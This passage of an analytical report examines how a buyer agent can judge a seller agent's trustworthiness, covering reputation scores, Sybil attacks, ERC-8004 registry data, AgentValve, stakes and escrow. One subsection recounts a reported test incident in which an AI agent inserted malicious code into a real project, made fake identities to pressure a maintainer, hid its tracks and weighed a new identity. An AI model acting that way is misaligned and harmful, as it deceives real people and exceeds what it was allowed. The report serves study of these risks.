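Chicago Booth notes that complaining takes more effort than saying nothing, so fear of retaliation isn't the only reason buyers stay silent. It adds that a seller has sued at least one buyer over negative feedback. It also describes a measure by the economists Nosko and Tadelis that divides good ratings by all transactions, including unrated ones. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) compares two sellers who each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, one from 120 transactions and the other from 150. Both are 99 per cent positive by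 the usual measure, but the new one gives them 82.5 and 66 per cent.

P should therefore find out how many jobs T has done, not just how many customers rated it. If T has had 40 customers and half left no rating, its 19 good ratings come from fewer than half of them. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) notes that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one, though a missing rating doesn't prove that a customer was dissatisfied.

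Agents could make reporting easier, since P can file a rating automatically after every job. P's software can record when the translation arrived and perhaps detect whether a chapter is missing. It can't report a leak that nobody has discovered, and a publisher that discovers one may prefer not to announce it. Better rules for ratings will therefore improve P's knowledge of T's quality more than its knowledge of T's discretion.

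### When the agent behind the record changes

The beta formula assumes that an agent has a fixed chance of doing a job well, as ElSalamouny (2009) points out. Teacy and colleagues acknowledge that TRAVOS makes the same, often unsafe, assumption. The assumption is a fair approximation for a human translator, whose skill changes slowly. But T keeps its identifier and its record of 20 jobs even if its operator replaces the model, rewrites the instructions or sells the business. The model's supplier might also update it without telling the operator.

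An agent can behave differently from its record even when nobody has changed the agent. Hu and Rong warn that another agent could gradually nudge a language model into acting out of character during a conversation. They base this on known weaknesses of such models and don't estimate how often it would happen.

These changes affect different parts of the record. A new model makes T's old ratings weaker evidence of quality, but the same people still run the business. A sale may leave the translations as good as before while giving a stranger access to every manuscript.

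The operator of a registry, or P itself, could deal with a known change in several ways. Suppose T switches to a new model after its 20 jobs, and then does two good jobs and two bad ones:

| Treatment of the old record | T's score just after the switch | T's score four jobs later |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it all | 0.909 | 0.846 |
| Reset it to nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Discount it to a quarter | 0.821 | 0.705 |
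| Keep a separate record for each version | 0.909 for the old, 0.5 for the new | 0.909 for the old, 0.5 for the new |

Keeping the whole record can hide the new model's poor start behind the old model's success. A reset avoids this, but an operator then loses a good record by installing a better model or fixing a security hole, which gives operators a reason to conceal changes. A seller could also erase a bad record by making a trivial change, much like whitewashing. Discounting the old record is a compromise, but somebody has to choose how much of it to count. A quarter may be too little after a small correction to the instructions and too much after a switch to an unrelated model.

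Keeping a separate record for each version of an agent preserves the most information, because P can see both the old and new records and decide how far the old one still applies. P might give the old ratings less weight until the new version has enough of its own. But an operator that updates its agent every week will have many records, each too short to be much use to P. It would help to start a new record only for changes that could plausibly affect the work, and to keep the operator's record separate from the model's.

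P has to know about the change to use any of these options except keeping everything. Attestation can reveal a new program or model if the measurement covers it, but not a new owner. If the operator conceals the change, a forgetting factor will lower the score only after bad reports arrive. P could therefore require T's operator to state in the signed agreement which model it will use and who owns the business, so that a false answer would at least be a breach of contract. If the business changed hands last month, P should treat the new owner as a newcomer when deciding whether to trust it with secrets, even if the old translations were good.

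## Detecting and limiting faked reputations

T's 19 good ratings are useful to P only if real customers wrote them. T's operator could have opened 20 accounts, hired its own agent from each and written every rating itself, including one that reported a late job to make the record look natural. Such accounts, all secretly controlled by one party, are called Sybil identities. The computer scientist John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed how hard it is to keep them out of an open network.

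### Why a better formula isn't enough

Douceur asked how a participant could tell that two identities belong to different parties if no authority vouches for either. A network can give every identity a task meant to be too hard for one party to do many times over, such as a computing puzzle, but a party with 50 times the computing power of the weakest machine the network wants to admit can still pass as 50 participants. If the network doesn't test everyone at the same moment, the party can solve the puzzles one after another and create as many identities as it likes. Letting existing members vouch for newcomers fails once a cheat controls enough members. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination.

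Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, asked whether a clever way of calculating scores could at least make the fakes useless. They called a reputation function symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on which agents gave them. They proved that no symmetric function resists Sybil identities, apart from useless ones such as giving everybody the same score. The idea of the proof is simple:

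1. Take any network in which an honest agent, R, scores higher than a cheat, M.
2. M creates a fake identity for every agent in the network and copies all the ratings between them.
3. There are now two identical networks. A symmetric function has no way to tell them apart, so it gives R and the fake R the same score.
4. M controls the fake R, and so has an identity that scores as well as R.

The beta score is symmetric if everyone's reports count equally, so 20 fake reports give T exactly the same 0.909 as 20 real ones.

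The only way around the proof is to measure trust from a chosen starting point. If P starts from itself and follows the ratings outwards, it reaches M's copy of the network only if a real agent has rated an agent in that copy.

Reputation scores need a trusted starting point, but that alone doesn't stop an agent from raising its score with fake agents. In the three-agent EigenTrust example, A was the pre-trusted agent and C scored 0.151. If C creates a fake agent, D, and the two rate only each other, C's score rises to 0.261, above B's, and D scores another 0.209. This happens because the imaginary customer who reaches C now goes back and forth between C and D until they happen to restart at A. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which scores based on flow through the network avoid this weakness.

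### ERC-8004's three registries

ERC-8004 has no built-in starting point. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed it as an extension of A2A for agents whose owners don't know each other. They wanted the strength of the checks to rise with the value at risk, from ordering a pizza to a medical diagnosis. The standard has three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The entry is a token that its owner can sell, so a good record can change hands along with it.
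- The reputation registry stores ratings. Each consists of a number, two labels of the reviewer's choice and an optional link to further details, such as proof of payment. A reviewer can withdraw a rating, but it stays visible, and anyone can post a reply.
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by attestation or by running the job again.

In the protocol's first draft, a seller that accepted a job also gave the customer permission to rate the seller. The current version drops that step and lets any account rate any agent, except accounts belonging to the agent's owner or operators. This prevents sellers from blocking a customer's rating by withholding permission, but it also lets strangers post false negative ratings. It has less effect on self-praise, because a seller could already give permission to fake accounts it controlled. According to a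 later draft on the Ethereum site, which still included the permission step, Sybil attacks remained possible. That draft described the protocol's contribution as publishing ratings in a common format, and others were expected to build systems that judge the reviewers.

P can avoid the limit in Cheng and Friedman's theorem by counting only ratings from reviewers it trusts. The registry's built-in function for averaging ratings allows this, because it requires a list of reviewers to include. But P has never dealt with any of T's reviewers.

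### What the registries contained in May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every entry in the identity and reputation registries on three blockchains, from launch to 13 May 2026. They found no validation registry operating on any of the three blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
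| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting a score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the 173,473 registrations are not working services. The researchers checked only that an agent's file lists a service address, although the abstract calls these addresses "live", so fewer agents may answer than list an address. The same stock description of a trading agent appears in 49,187 entries, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain. But mass registration can be innocent. For example, an account associated with a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed almost all of them on to separate addresses.

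OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that, on Ethereum up to 9 June, about 95 per cent of agents had no recorded clients and agents rarely rated one another. In the discussion that followed, a reader suggested that agents might be dealing with and rating one another off the blockchain, where their activity can't be counted. OB-David agreed that Ethereum's fees probably discourage ratings, and pointed to the greater activity on Base. But Base is also where Xiong and colleagues flagged the largest share of reviewers, so its higher number of ratings may not reflect more customers.

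The ratings are hard to compare. Scores labelled "review" on Ethereum have a median of 4, but the middle half of them runs from 4 to 86, apparently because some reviewers marked out of 5 and others out of 100. Other entries aren't opinions, such as the several hundred on Base that record an agent's revenue in dollars.

Averaging makes this worse. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one more rating can move the average to any target *t*:

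*new rating = (n + 1) × t − n × m*

The registry accepts almost any number, positive or negative. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero. P could ignore anything outside the range from 0 to 100. A cheat would then need several top ratings instead of one enormous one:

*ratings needed = n × (t − m) / (100 − t), rounded up*

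An agent with four ratings that average 85 needs two more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. Few agents have enough ratings to make this very difficult. On each chain, the median agent would need one top rating, and between 68 and 88 per cent of agents would need five or fewer.

T's operator could have bought a record of 20 ratings, at the median fee per rating, for $1.10 on Ethereum or about 5 cents on Base, plus the small cost of opening the accounts. One leak would earn it $5,000. Most agents in the registries have so far had far less to gain from a false record. Among agents on Base whose income the researchers could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents in total.

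Almost no reviewers showed that they had been customers. At least 98.7 per cent of the ratings on each chain included neither a payment proof nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8 per cent of reviewers had never made the type of payment that x402 uses. Even a claimed payment is weak evidence, because the registry doesn't check it. Flagged reviewers wrote 92.6 per cent of the Base ratings that cited a payment and the same share of those that cited nothing.

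### The shared-funder test

Xiong and colleagues decided which reviewers were coordinated by tracing who had funded their blockchain accounts. A new account normally needs a little currency to pay its first fee, so somebody has to send it some. The researchers found the first sender for each reviewer, then that sender's first sender, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose trails led back to the same account, on one chain or across several.

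This test can catch innocent people. If two strangers buy currency from the same exchange and withdraw it to new accounts, and the exchange sends both withdrawals from one ordinary account, the test groups the new accounts because they share a first funder. A wallet company that gives new users a small starting balance would have the same effect. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that are smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but they don't mention excluding exchanges' ordinary accounts. The test can also miss cheats, who can fund each fake account from a different source or through a smart contract.

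The behaviour of some groups is much harder to explain by a shared exchange. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder financed 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the chain's total. Of those 21,863 ratings, 73 per cent gave a score of exactly 70. On Base, a single operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never made another transaction.

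Coordinated reviewers aren't necessarily trying to deceive anyone. A company that monitors agents and publishes automatic scores from several accounts would produce much the same pattern. The flagged ratings also affected scores differently on each blockchain. When Xiong and colleagues removed them and recalculated the scores of agents that still had other ratings, the median change on Ethereum was a fall of 11 points, which fits self-praise. On BNB Smart Chain it was a rise of 9.1 points, so the flagged ratings had mostly been lowering scores there, and on Base there was hardly any change. The study is therefore good evidence that independent customers wrote few of these ratings, but weaker evidence of how many reviewers were cheating.

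### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to the standard. It should define a test for whether an agent is active, and search tools should hide agents that fail it. Each label should have a fixed unit and range, with one label reserved for an overall rating. Summaries should use a median or a trimmed average and limit how much any reviewer can contribute, since one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. Ratings should refer to a payment or task that the registry can verify, or summaries should at least count verified and unverified ratings separately. Influencing a score should cost more as the score becomes more valuable. The standard should also include a default Sybil filter that groups reviewers by funder or by verified identity and caps each group's influence.

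They haven't built or tested these changes, and some would help less than they seem to. Using the median protects an agent from one absurd rating, but it doesn't help when most of the ratings are fake, as may be the case on Base. A default filter based on funders would build the false alarms into the standard, and the ratings of honest customers of a large exchange might count for almost nothing.

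The researchers sent their findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper in response to their comments, which the paper doesn't describe. The standard is partly defensible because, as its text fairly states, its designers never meant the raw average to serve as a trust score. They were relying on other systems to rate the reviewers, but those systems had not appeared by the time of the study, so an agent that consults the registry today has to build its own.

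### An agent that made its own supporters

The groups that Xiong and colleagues found were crude, with the same scores and labels repeated thousands of times. Language-model agents could make fakes much more convincing, and at least one has created fake identities without being told to. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing several models on a hacking challenge in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, which the maintainer refused to do. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

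AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone, but it had given the agent open internet access and turned off the developer's filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. AISI recorded unsanctioned actions in only 10 of 122 runs, and can't say how likely they are in other settings or when the agent understands that it is dealing with real people.

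The incident shows that an agent with a difficult goal can come up with Sybil identities to reach it, so T's operator might be honest and still have an agent that invents customers. It doesn't show that agents are faking ratings in markets. It also weakens the case for relying on filters that look for repetitive text, because an agent can give each fake its own history and style.

### Trust as a limited capacity

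P could use a method that limits the damage from fakes, however many there are, without trying to recognise them. Each link in a trust graph gets a capacity, the largest sum that one agent is prepared to risk on another. P's trust in T is then the largest total amount that can flow from P to T along all the routes between them.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two honest agents, A and C, and a malicious one, B, who controls four Sybil identities. Only two links lead from the honest agents into B's group, each with a capacity of 10. Anything that flows from an honest agent to B or one of its fakes has to cross one of those links, so the honest agents can have at most 20 at risk. Even if B adds 10,000 more identities and gives them links of 1,000 to one another, the limit is still 20. To raise it, B has to persuade an honest agent to extend more trust.

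If T's 20 customers are all fakes that no honest agent has dealt with, the flow from P to T is zero. Unfortunately, it's also zero if the customers are genuine but neither P nor anyone P trusts has dealt with them.

### AgentValve

Zhang and colleagues built this idea into AgentValve, a system for approving payments between agents on a blockchain. If P and T both used it, the $400 payment would go as follows:

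1. P asks a separate program for one or more routes of trust links to T that can carry $400 between them.
2. A smart contract checks the routes, pays T and reserves $400 of capacity along them. No other payment can use that capacity in the meantime.
3. P rates the job. A good rating releases the capacity and adds $400 to a direct link from P to T. A neutral one only releases the capacity, and a bad one destroys it.
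4. If P gives no rating before a deadline, anyone can ask the contract to treat the rating as neutral.

The reservation in the second step prevents two buyers from relying on the same link at the same moment and together risking twice its capacity. T already has its money when it gets a bad rating, so the rating doesn't get P a refund, but it reduces what T's group can take from the next buyer.

Because bad ratings destroy capacity, cheats can also pose as buyers and leave false bad ratings until honest agents have too little capacity left to trade. AgentValve limits this attack by letting a buyer gain capacity towards honest agents only by paying one of them and then rating the job as good, and by capping the number of links in any route at a fixed number, *H*. The cheats can then destroy at most *H* − 1 times what they have paid to honest agents. With a limit of 10 links, $100 in payments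 could destroy up to $900 of capacity. The attack may cost the cheats far less than $100, because they receive services for their money and might even get refunds.

The researchers tested a prototype of AgentValve on a trust graph of 1,055 accounts derived from Ethereum transactions. They marked parts of the graph as hostile and attached up to 10,000 Sybil identities. With AgentValve, the amount at risk stayed at the capacity of the links leading in, while under two simple global scores it grew in proportion to the number of fakes. AgentValve's result is mathematically guaranteed, so the test mainly confirms that the program follows the design. In a constructed worst case with a limit of 16 links, false ratings destroyed exactly 15 times what the attacker had paid.

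Turning away honest sellers is a bigger practical problem. The researchers tried 100 payments on the Ethereum graph, none larger than the median link of about $12. Even with the most generous limits on routes, AgentValve approved only half of them, and for 44 of the 100 the graph had too little capacity whatever the route. On an artificial graph with 8,192 accounts and many more links, it approved all 100. P's payment to T is more than 30 times the median Ethereum link, so it would probably fail today.

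Approving a payment between agents that already have a direct link costs between 4 and 21 cents, depending on Ethereum's fees. A single route of eight links would cost roughly 11 to 56 cents. These costs are trivial for a $400 translation but too high for the payments under ten cents that dominate x402.

AgentValve also starts from a set of agents it assumes to be honest, called TrustRoots, which receive the first capacity. A new seller can buy a link from a TrustRoot by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity, so a cheat who buys $400 of trust and then steals $400 gains nothing. A new buyer with no links also makes its first payment through a TrustRoot. If that root is dishonest and has extended trust to its accomplices, the buyer gets little protection. Somebody therefore has to choose the roots and monitor them, as with EigenTrust's pre-trusted agents.

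The limit of 20 in the example applies at any one moment, not to total losses. A seller that does honest work earns more capacity, which it can abuse later. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the capacity returns and the seller can defraud them again. A malicious buyer can also tie up capacity by reserving it, saying nothing until the deadline, and then reserving it again.

AgentValve would count only the $400 payment as at risk, not the $20,000 a leak would cost. If T leaked the manuscript and nobody found out, P would leave a good rating and add $400 to T's capacity. P could insist on routes that carry $20,000 instead, but a new translator might have to pay a $20,000 fee to qualify. The fee would deter a thief who hopes to earn $5,000 from a leak, but it would also deter honest newcomers.

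### Making each identity harder to get

The remaining defences make it more expensive or difficult to obtain many identities.

An entry fee is the simplest defence against fake customers. The fee would have to be more than $250 each for 20 fake customers to cost T's operator more than it earns from one leak. Few genuine customers would pay that for the right to review a translation. Even $250 would be too low if the operator used the same false record to attract several manuscripts.

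Tying ratings to payments adds little protection, because a fake customer's payment goes straight back to T's operator. Twenty jobs at $400 would move $8,000 in a circle. If a marketplace took a 5 per cent commission, the record would cost $400, and the commission would have to exceed 62.5 per cent for the record to cost more than a leak earns. Ling and colleagues found that circular payments are already common in x402. Matching payments to ratings is also difficult. Of the 669 Base ratings that cited an x402 payment identifier, 668 referred to payments into one shared escrow account, so Xiong and colleagues couldn't link those payments to particular agents.

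Proof of personhood gives each human being one credential, so that nobody can pose as 20 reviewers. An issuer might check government documents, or scan each applicant's iris and compare it with earlier scans, as the World project does. Another proposal is to hold gatherings in many places at the same time, since nobody can attend two at once. This addresses Douceur's point about testing everyone simultaneously. Combined with per-service pseudonyms, personhood credentials would let a registry count one rating per person. One person could still run a thousand agents, as long as they shared one vote. The main weakness is that people can lend or sell their credentials. T's operator could get its 20 customers by paying 20 people $20 each, a total of $400.

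When an agent is bound to a legal entity, a registered company vouches for it with a credential that P can check against a company register. Setting up 20 shell companies would take T's operator more effort than opening 20 accounts, though shell companies are cheap in some countries. More importantly, a real company has an address, and directors who may have to answer for what it does.

Each method keeps out some honest people as well as cheats:

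| Defence | Honest parties it excludes |
|---|---|
| Entry fee | Occasional customers and anyone short of money |
| Ratings tied to payment | Customers who paid by another route, used a free service or had a deal collapse before payment |
| Proof of personhood | People without documents or unwilling to give biometric data, and companies, which aren't persons |
| Binding to a legal entity | Hobbyists, informal traders and anyone with a good reason to stay anonymous |
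| Trust as capacity | Newcomers, and established sellers whose customers have no connection with the buyer |

These exclusions are a serious drawback for a public registry that wants to admit everyone. But P is making only one decision, so it can be choosier and doesn't need to know whether all 20 of T's customers were real. It could ask T to name three who are registered publishers, look up their web addresses independently and ask each to confirm its rating with a signature. Three confirmed customers would be better evidence than 19 good ratings from unknown accounts, although T may refuse to name them because its customers want to keep their manuscripts confidential.

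## When a good record is a reason to behave well

So far P has treated T's record as evidence of what T is like. The record also gives T's operator a reason to keep T honest, because it attracts customers and would lose its value if someone caught T cheating. That reason can be weak even when the record is good evidence. If the operator plans to close the business next month, the 19 good ratings still suggest that T translates well, but the operator has few future customers to lose.

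*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies reputation as a motive for good conduct, not as a sign of skill. It mentions a partial remedy for the problem of the retiring operator, which Tadelis analysed. If the operator can sell T's name, it has a reason to keep that name clean until it retires. ERC-8004 allows such sales, but the buyer gets a record that someone else earned. Trade in names therefore gives operators more reason to behave well, but makes a good record weaker evidence about whoever now holds the name.

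### Why newcomers pay for cheap names

An operator has little to fear from a bad record if it can drop its identity and start again under a new one, a practice called whitewashing. Friedman and Resnick recount a press report about a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found her out, she moved to other groups and did the same.

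Online names are often cheap pseudonyms, meaning that they cost almost nothing to replace. If customers treated a new name as well as an old one with a clean record, a cheat could escape a bad record by changing names. Customers therefore have to treat all newcomers worse, because they can't tell the honest ones from returning cheats.

Friedman and Resnick calculated the loss using a simple game in which players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheater gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them.

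If nobody can change names, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and everyone does best by cooperating. If players can change names freely, this punishment fails, because a cheater can take the payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer. The players could agree to stop cooperating altogether after any cheating, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everybody.

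In a sturdier arrangement, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who cheat them some of the time. An established player then has no reason to cheat its equals, since it would have to take a new name and start again as a newcomer. Each player loses about half a unit over its time in the game. If players stay for ten rounds on average, they lose about 5 per cent of what full cooperation would give them, and if they stay for four, about 14 per cent.

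Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than always distrusting newcomers. Distrusting them only after a round in which somebody cheated would help little, because somebody cheats by mistake in almost every round, and newcomers would nearly always face distrust.

In a real market, a new seller may pay its dues by charging less. T's $400 quote, against $900 from the known firm, may include such a discount. A marketplace could instead charge everyone an entry fee for each new name, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep out poor honest people. Friedman and Resnick prefer an issuer that signs only one name per person in each market, without seeing the name. Choosing such a name would commit a participant to keeping it, and others could distrust anyone without one. In their model, this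 restores full cooperation, assuming that people don't sell their names to cheats.

### What an established name was worth on eBay

Ordinary sales figures are a poor guide to the value of a good record, because sellers who have one may also write better descriptions or stock better goods. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. Their co-author John Swanson was a dealer in old postcards with a score of more than 2,000 and a single negative rating. He prepared pairs of similar lots and randomly assigned one lot in each pair to his own name and the other to one of seven new names. He gave buyers the same service under every name.

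Across 198 pairs, 63 per cent of the lots listed under the established name sold, compared with 56 per cent of those under the new names. After allowing for unsold lots, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1 per cent more, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent range from slightly below zero to almost 20 per cent. Loyal customers may explain part of the difference. Counting bidders separately for each lot, people who had rated Swanson before the experiment made up 24 per cent of bidders under his own name and 11 per cent under the new names.

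The researchers then bought from three of the new sellers and left each of them one or two negative ratings. In 35 further pairs, those sellers did not do measurably worse than new sellers without negatives. The sample was small, but Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the total score beside the item, which had hardly changed. If so, sellers had little reason to fear one or two negative ratings.

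On a $400 translation, an 8.1 per cent premium would be worth about $32, so T's operator would need more than 150 jobs to earn $5,000 from the premium. Publishers with confidential manuscripts probably care more about a seller's name than postcard collectors do, and some may refuse to hire a newcomer at any price. T's name would then be valuable mainly because it brings in work that T couldn't get without it.

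### How much T must stand to lose

Suppose T earns its operator a profit of $50 a week. After losing its name, it would need 10 weeks to build an equally good record and would earn nothing in the meantime. The operator values a dollar next week at 99 cents today, a discount factor of 0.99. Losing the name would therefore cost it:

*$50 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰) = about $473*

It would also forfeit any stake it had deposited. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if:

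*gain ≤ chance of detection × (stake + profit lost while rebuilding)*

The gain from a leak is $5,000, so the smallest stake that deters it depends heavily on the chance of detection:

| Chance of detection | Stake needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | $4,527 |
| 50% | $9,527 |
| 10% | $49,527 |

T's reputation gives it very little reason not to leak here. Even if T could never earn anything again, its lost profits would be worth only $4,950 today, slightly less than it would gain from one leak. The $473 figure also depends on a good record taking time to build. An operator that could buy 20 convincing ratings on Ethereum for $1.10 and start work again the next day would lose almost nothing.

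The condition simplifies the problem by assuming that the operator cares only about its average profit, that the penalty follows the leak immediately, and that T holds only one manuscript. If T held five, the operator could sell them all for $25,000 and forfeit a single deposit. In practice, P would have to guess the gain, T's profits and the chance of detection. Leaks are hard to trace, so the bottom row of the table may be the most realistic.

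### When a better reputation increases the temptation

The calculation above keeps T's business the same size, but a better record brings an agent larger jobs, and so more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this mathematically. In the model, how much business customers entrust to an agent depends on its reputation's level (how good its ratings are) and maturity (how much evidence supports them, with recent evidence counting for more). An agent attracts no customers if it has excellent ratings but no history, or a long history of terrible ratings.

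In each period the agent chooses whether to be honest or cheat. If it is honest, it earns a fixed share of the business as a fee and decides how much to spend on the quality of its work. If it cheats, it immediately takes a larger share of the business, but loses any stake and pays a fixed cost to re-establish itself. In the main version, it also starts again with a very low level and maturity.

A better reputation therefore increases both what the agent would lose by cheating and what it could steal. When reputations change slowly and there is no stake, the second effect is stronger if:

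*share it can steal > fee share / (1 − discount factor)*

The right-hand side is today's value of earning the fee for ever. In the researchers' main example, the agent can steal 70 per cent of the business and the honest fee is 6 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.9 per period, the fees are worth 60 per cent of the business, so a better reputation makes cheating more tempting. With a factor of 0.95, they are worth 120 per cent, so a better reputation makes cheating less tempting.

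A stronger temptation to cheat doesn't necessarily make cheating profitable, because the profit also depends on the reset cost and on how well the agent would do under a new name. At a discount factor of 0.9, the model's formula implies that an agent does best by staying honest while it has less than about 45 per cent of the most business it could have, and by cheating once it has more. An agent with a long clean record could therefore commit one large theft without any change in its model, owner or motives.

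Gatta and colleagues also compared an agent that must start afresh after cheating with one that keeps its name and gets a lower rating. Cheating was generally worthwhile in fewer situations when the agent had to start afresh. Registries that average ratings therefore risk deterring cheating too little. If one customer reported a leak, T's beta score would drop only from 0.909 to 0.870, and the operator might just keep the name. A marketplace could deter theft better by cancelling an agent's whole record when somebody proves a theft.

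A stake makes cheating more expensive in the model, but it also makes honest work less profitable, because the agent could have used the locked money elsewhere. Each additional customer requires a larger deposit, so the agent gains less from attracting customers and has less reason to do excellent work. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating and suggest paying interest on it.

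At T's discount rate, having $4,527 locked up costs the operator about $45 a week, which leaves $5 of its $50 profit. A stake of $9,527 would cost $95 a week, so the operator would do better to close. The researchers leave such "over-staking" for future work, but suspect that it could make cheating more attractive than honesty.

Nobody has yet tested this theoretical model on market data, and two of its assumptions fit the manuscript case badly. It assumes that cheating is always penalised, but a leak may go unnoticed. It also assumes that an agent can't steal more than the value of the business it handles, but T could sell the manuscript for $5,000, which is 12.5 times its fee. In one set of calculations, raising the stake towards 30 per cent of the value of the business eventually removed every situation in which cheating was profitable. Thirty per cent of T's fee is only $120, too little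 to deter a $5,000 theft, so P should base the stake on what a thief could earn from the manuscript.

### How stakes and escrow work

If T's operator agreed to put up a stake, the arrangement could go as follows:

1. The operator deposits the money with a smart contract or a third party. The terms define misconduct and name a judge. They also state who receives a forfeited stake and when the operator may withdraw it.
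2. P checks that the deposit is large enough, that it doesn't also cover other customers' jobs, and that it will stay locked long enough for a leak to come to light.
3. P sends the manuscript.
4. If nobody makes a successful complaint before the period ends, the operator takes its money back.
5. If P complains and the judge finds T at fault, the operator forfeits the stake. Blockchain developers call this slashing.

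If a forfeited stake of more than $20,000 went entirely to the publisher, a dishonest publisher could profit by leaking its own book and blaming T. The terms could prevent this by capping the publisher's share at its loss and sending the rest to a charity.

Escrow is different because it holds the buyer's money instead of the seller's. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard form of it for agents on Ethereum, which is still a draft. P would use it like this:

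1. P creates a job with a description, a deadline and an evaluator, who will decide whether the work is acceptable. P names T as the provider.
2. P and T settle on $400, and P pays it into a smart contract. P can no longer withdraw the money on its own.
3. T delivers the translation and submits a reference to it, such as its hash, to the contract.
4. The evaluator either accepts the work, and the contract pays T, or rejects it, and the contract refunds P.
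5. If the evaluator hasn't decided by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to P.

This protects P from paying for a translation that never arrives, but it protects T less well. P may name itself as the evaluator, and could then use the translation and still reject it. Even with an independent evaluator, T gets nothing if the evaluator fails to act in time.

Escrow does little to prevent a leak. If the evaluator discovered the leak before paying, T's operator would lose the $400 fee as well as the $473 from rebuilding, still far less than $5,000. A developer could add a stake to the standard through a "hook", an optional program that can block a step until the parties meet a condition, such as a deposit from T.

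### Who decides that T is at fault

A smart contract can hold and move money, but it can't determine whether T's operator sold a manuscript. For some calculations, the evaluator can be a program that checks a mathematical proof, but somebody has to investigate a leak. CryptoSlate's *Can crypto protect us against the growing web of economic AI agents?* quotes a participant in the discussion of ERC-8183 who complained that "everyone verifies the payment, nobody verifies the work". The article argues that whoever controls evaluation will control the marketplace.

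Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can accept or reject work as it pleases, and their standard provides no appeal. For valuable jobs they suggest relying on the evaluator's reputation or requiring a stake from it too, but then somebody has to judge the evaluator. Friedman and Resnick saw an advantage in entry fees because a marketplace can collect them without judging anyone's conduct.

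Wrongful findings also weaken deterrence, because an operator that might lose its stake anyway gains less by being honest. The condition becomes:

*gain ≤ (chance of detection − chance of a wrongful finding) × (stake + profit lost while rebuilding)*

Suppose the judge catches half of all leaks but also blames an honest T 10 per cent of the time. The stake would have to rise from $9,527 to $12,027, and an honest operator would lose an average of $1,250 on a job that pays $400, so it would sensibly refuse. Large stakes therefore work only where the judge rarely makes mistakes, which is more plausible for a missed deadline than for a leak with several possible sources.

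### Who can afford the deposit

A stake of $4,527 is more than T's profit for 90 weeks. Hu and Rong warn that stakes may favour wealthy agents, and wealth is not evidence of honesty. An established criminal business might find the money more easily than a student who runs a good translation agent from home.

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, suggests that agents without assets could pledge their reputation as collateral, with damage to it as the penalty for default. This wouldn't help T, because the condition already counts the $473 T would lose if it lost its name. A guarantor could put up money for a fee, but would first have to work out whether T is honest, which is the same problem P faces.

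### Agents and saboteurs that money doesn't deter

Xu also argues that nobody can shame or imprison an agent, or fine it in any meaningful way. If so, threatening T with a penalty may not change what T does. For now, though, the stake belongs to T's operator, who does care about money. The operator chooses T's model, writes its instructions and decides whether to keep copies of customers' files. A stake gives the operator a reason to make those choices carefully and to protect T against prompt injection.

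This works only as far as the operator controls T. In the AISI test, an agent invented identities although nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and a deposit by its operator would not necessarily have stopped it. Experiments can test whether language models themselves change their behaviour when they face a penalty. The reply fails altogether for the independent agents that Xu hopes for, which would own their assets and have no operator.

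Saboteurs are harder to deter, because they may want the harm itself. A rival that expects to gain $50,000 from ruining the book's launch could pay T's operator $20,000 for the file, which would more than cover the loss of a $9,527 stake. Somebody with a grudge against the author might accept any loss. Friedman and Resnick assume that a few saboteurs will always exist, and point out that if one malicious act could bring down a whole system, somebody would probably do it for fun. When newcomers pay dues in their game, a saboteur can harm only the partners it meets, and the others go on cooperating. That limit doesn't protect P once it has sent T the complete manuscript.

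## How well language-model agents judge other agents

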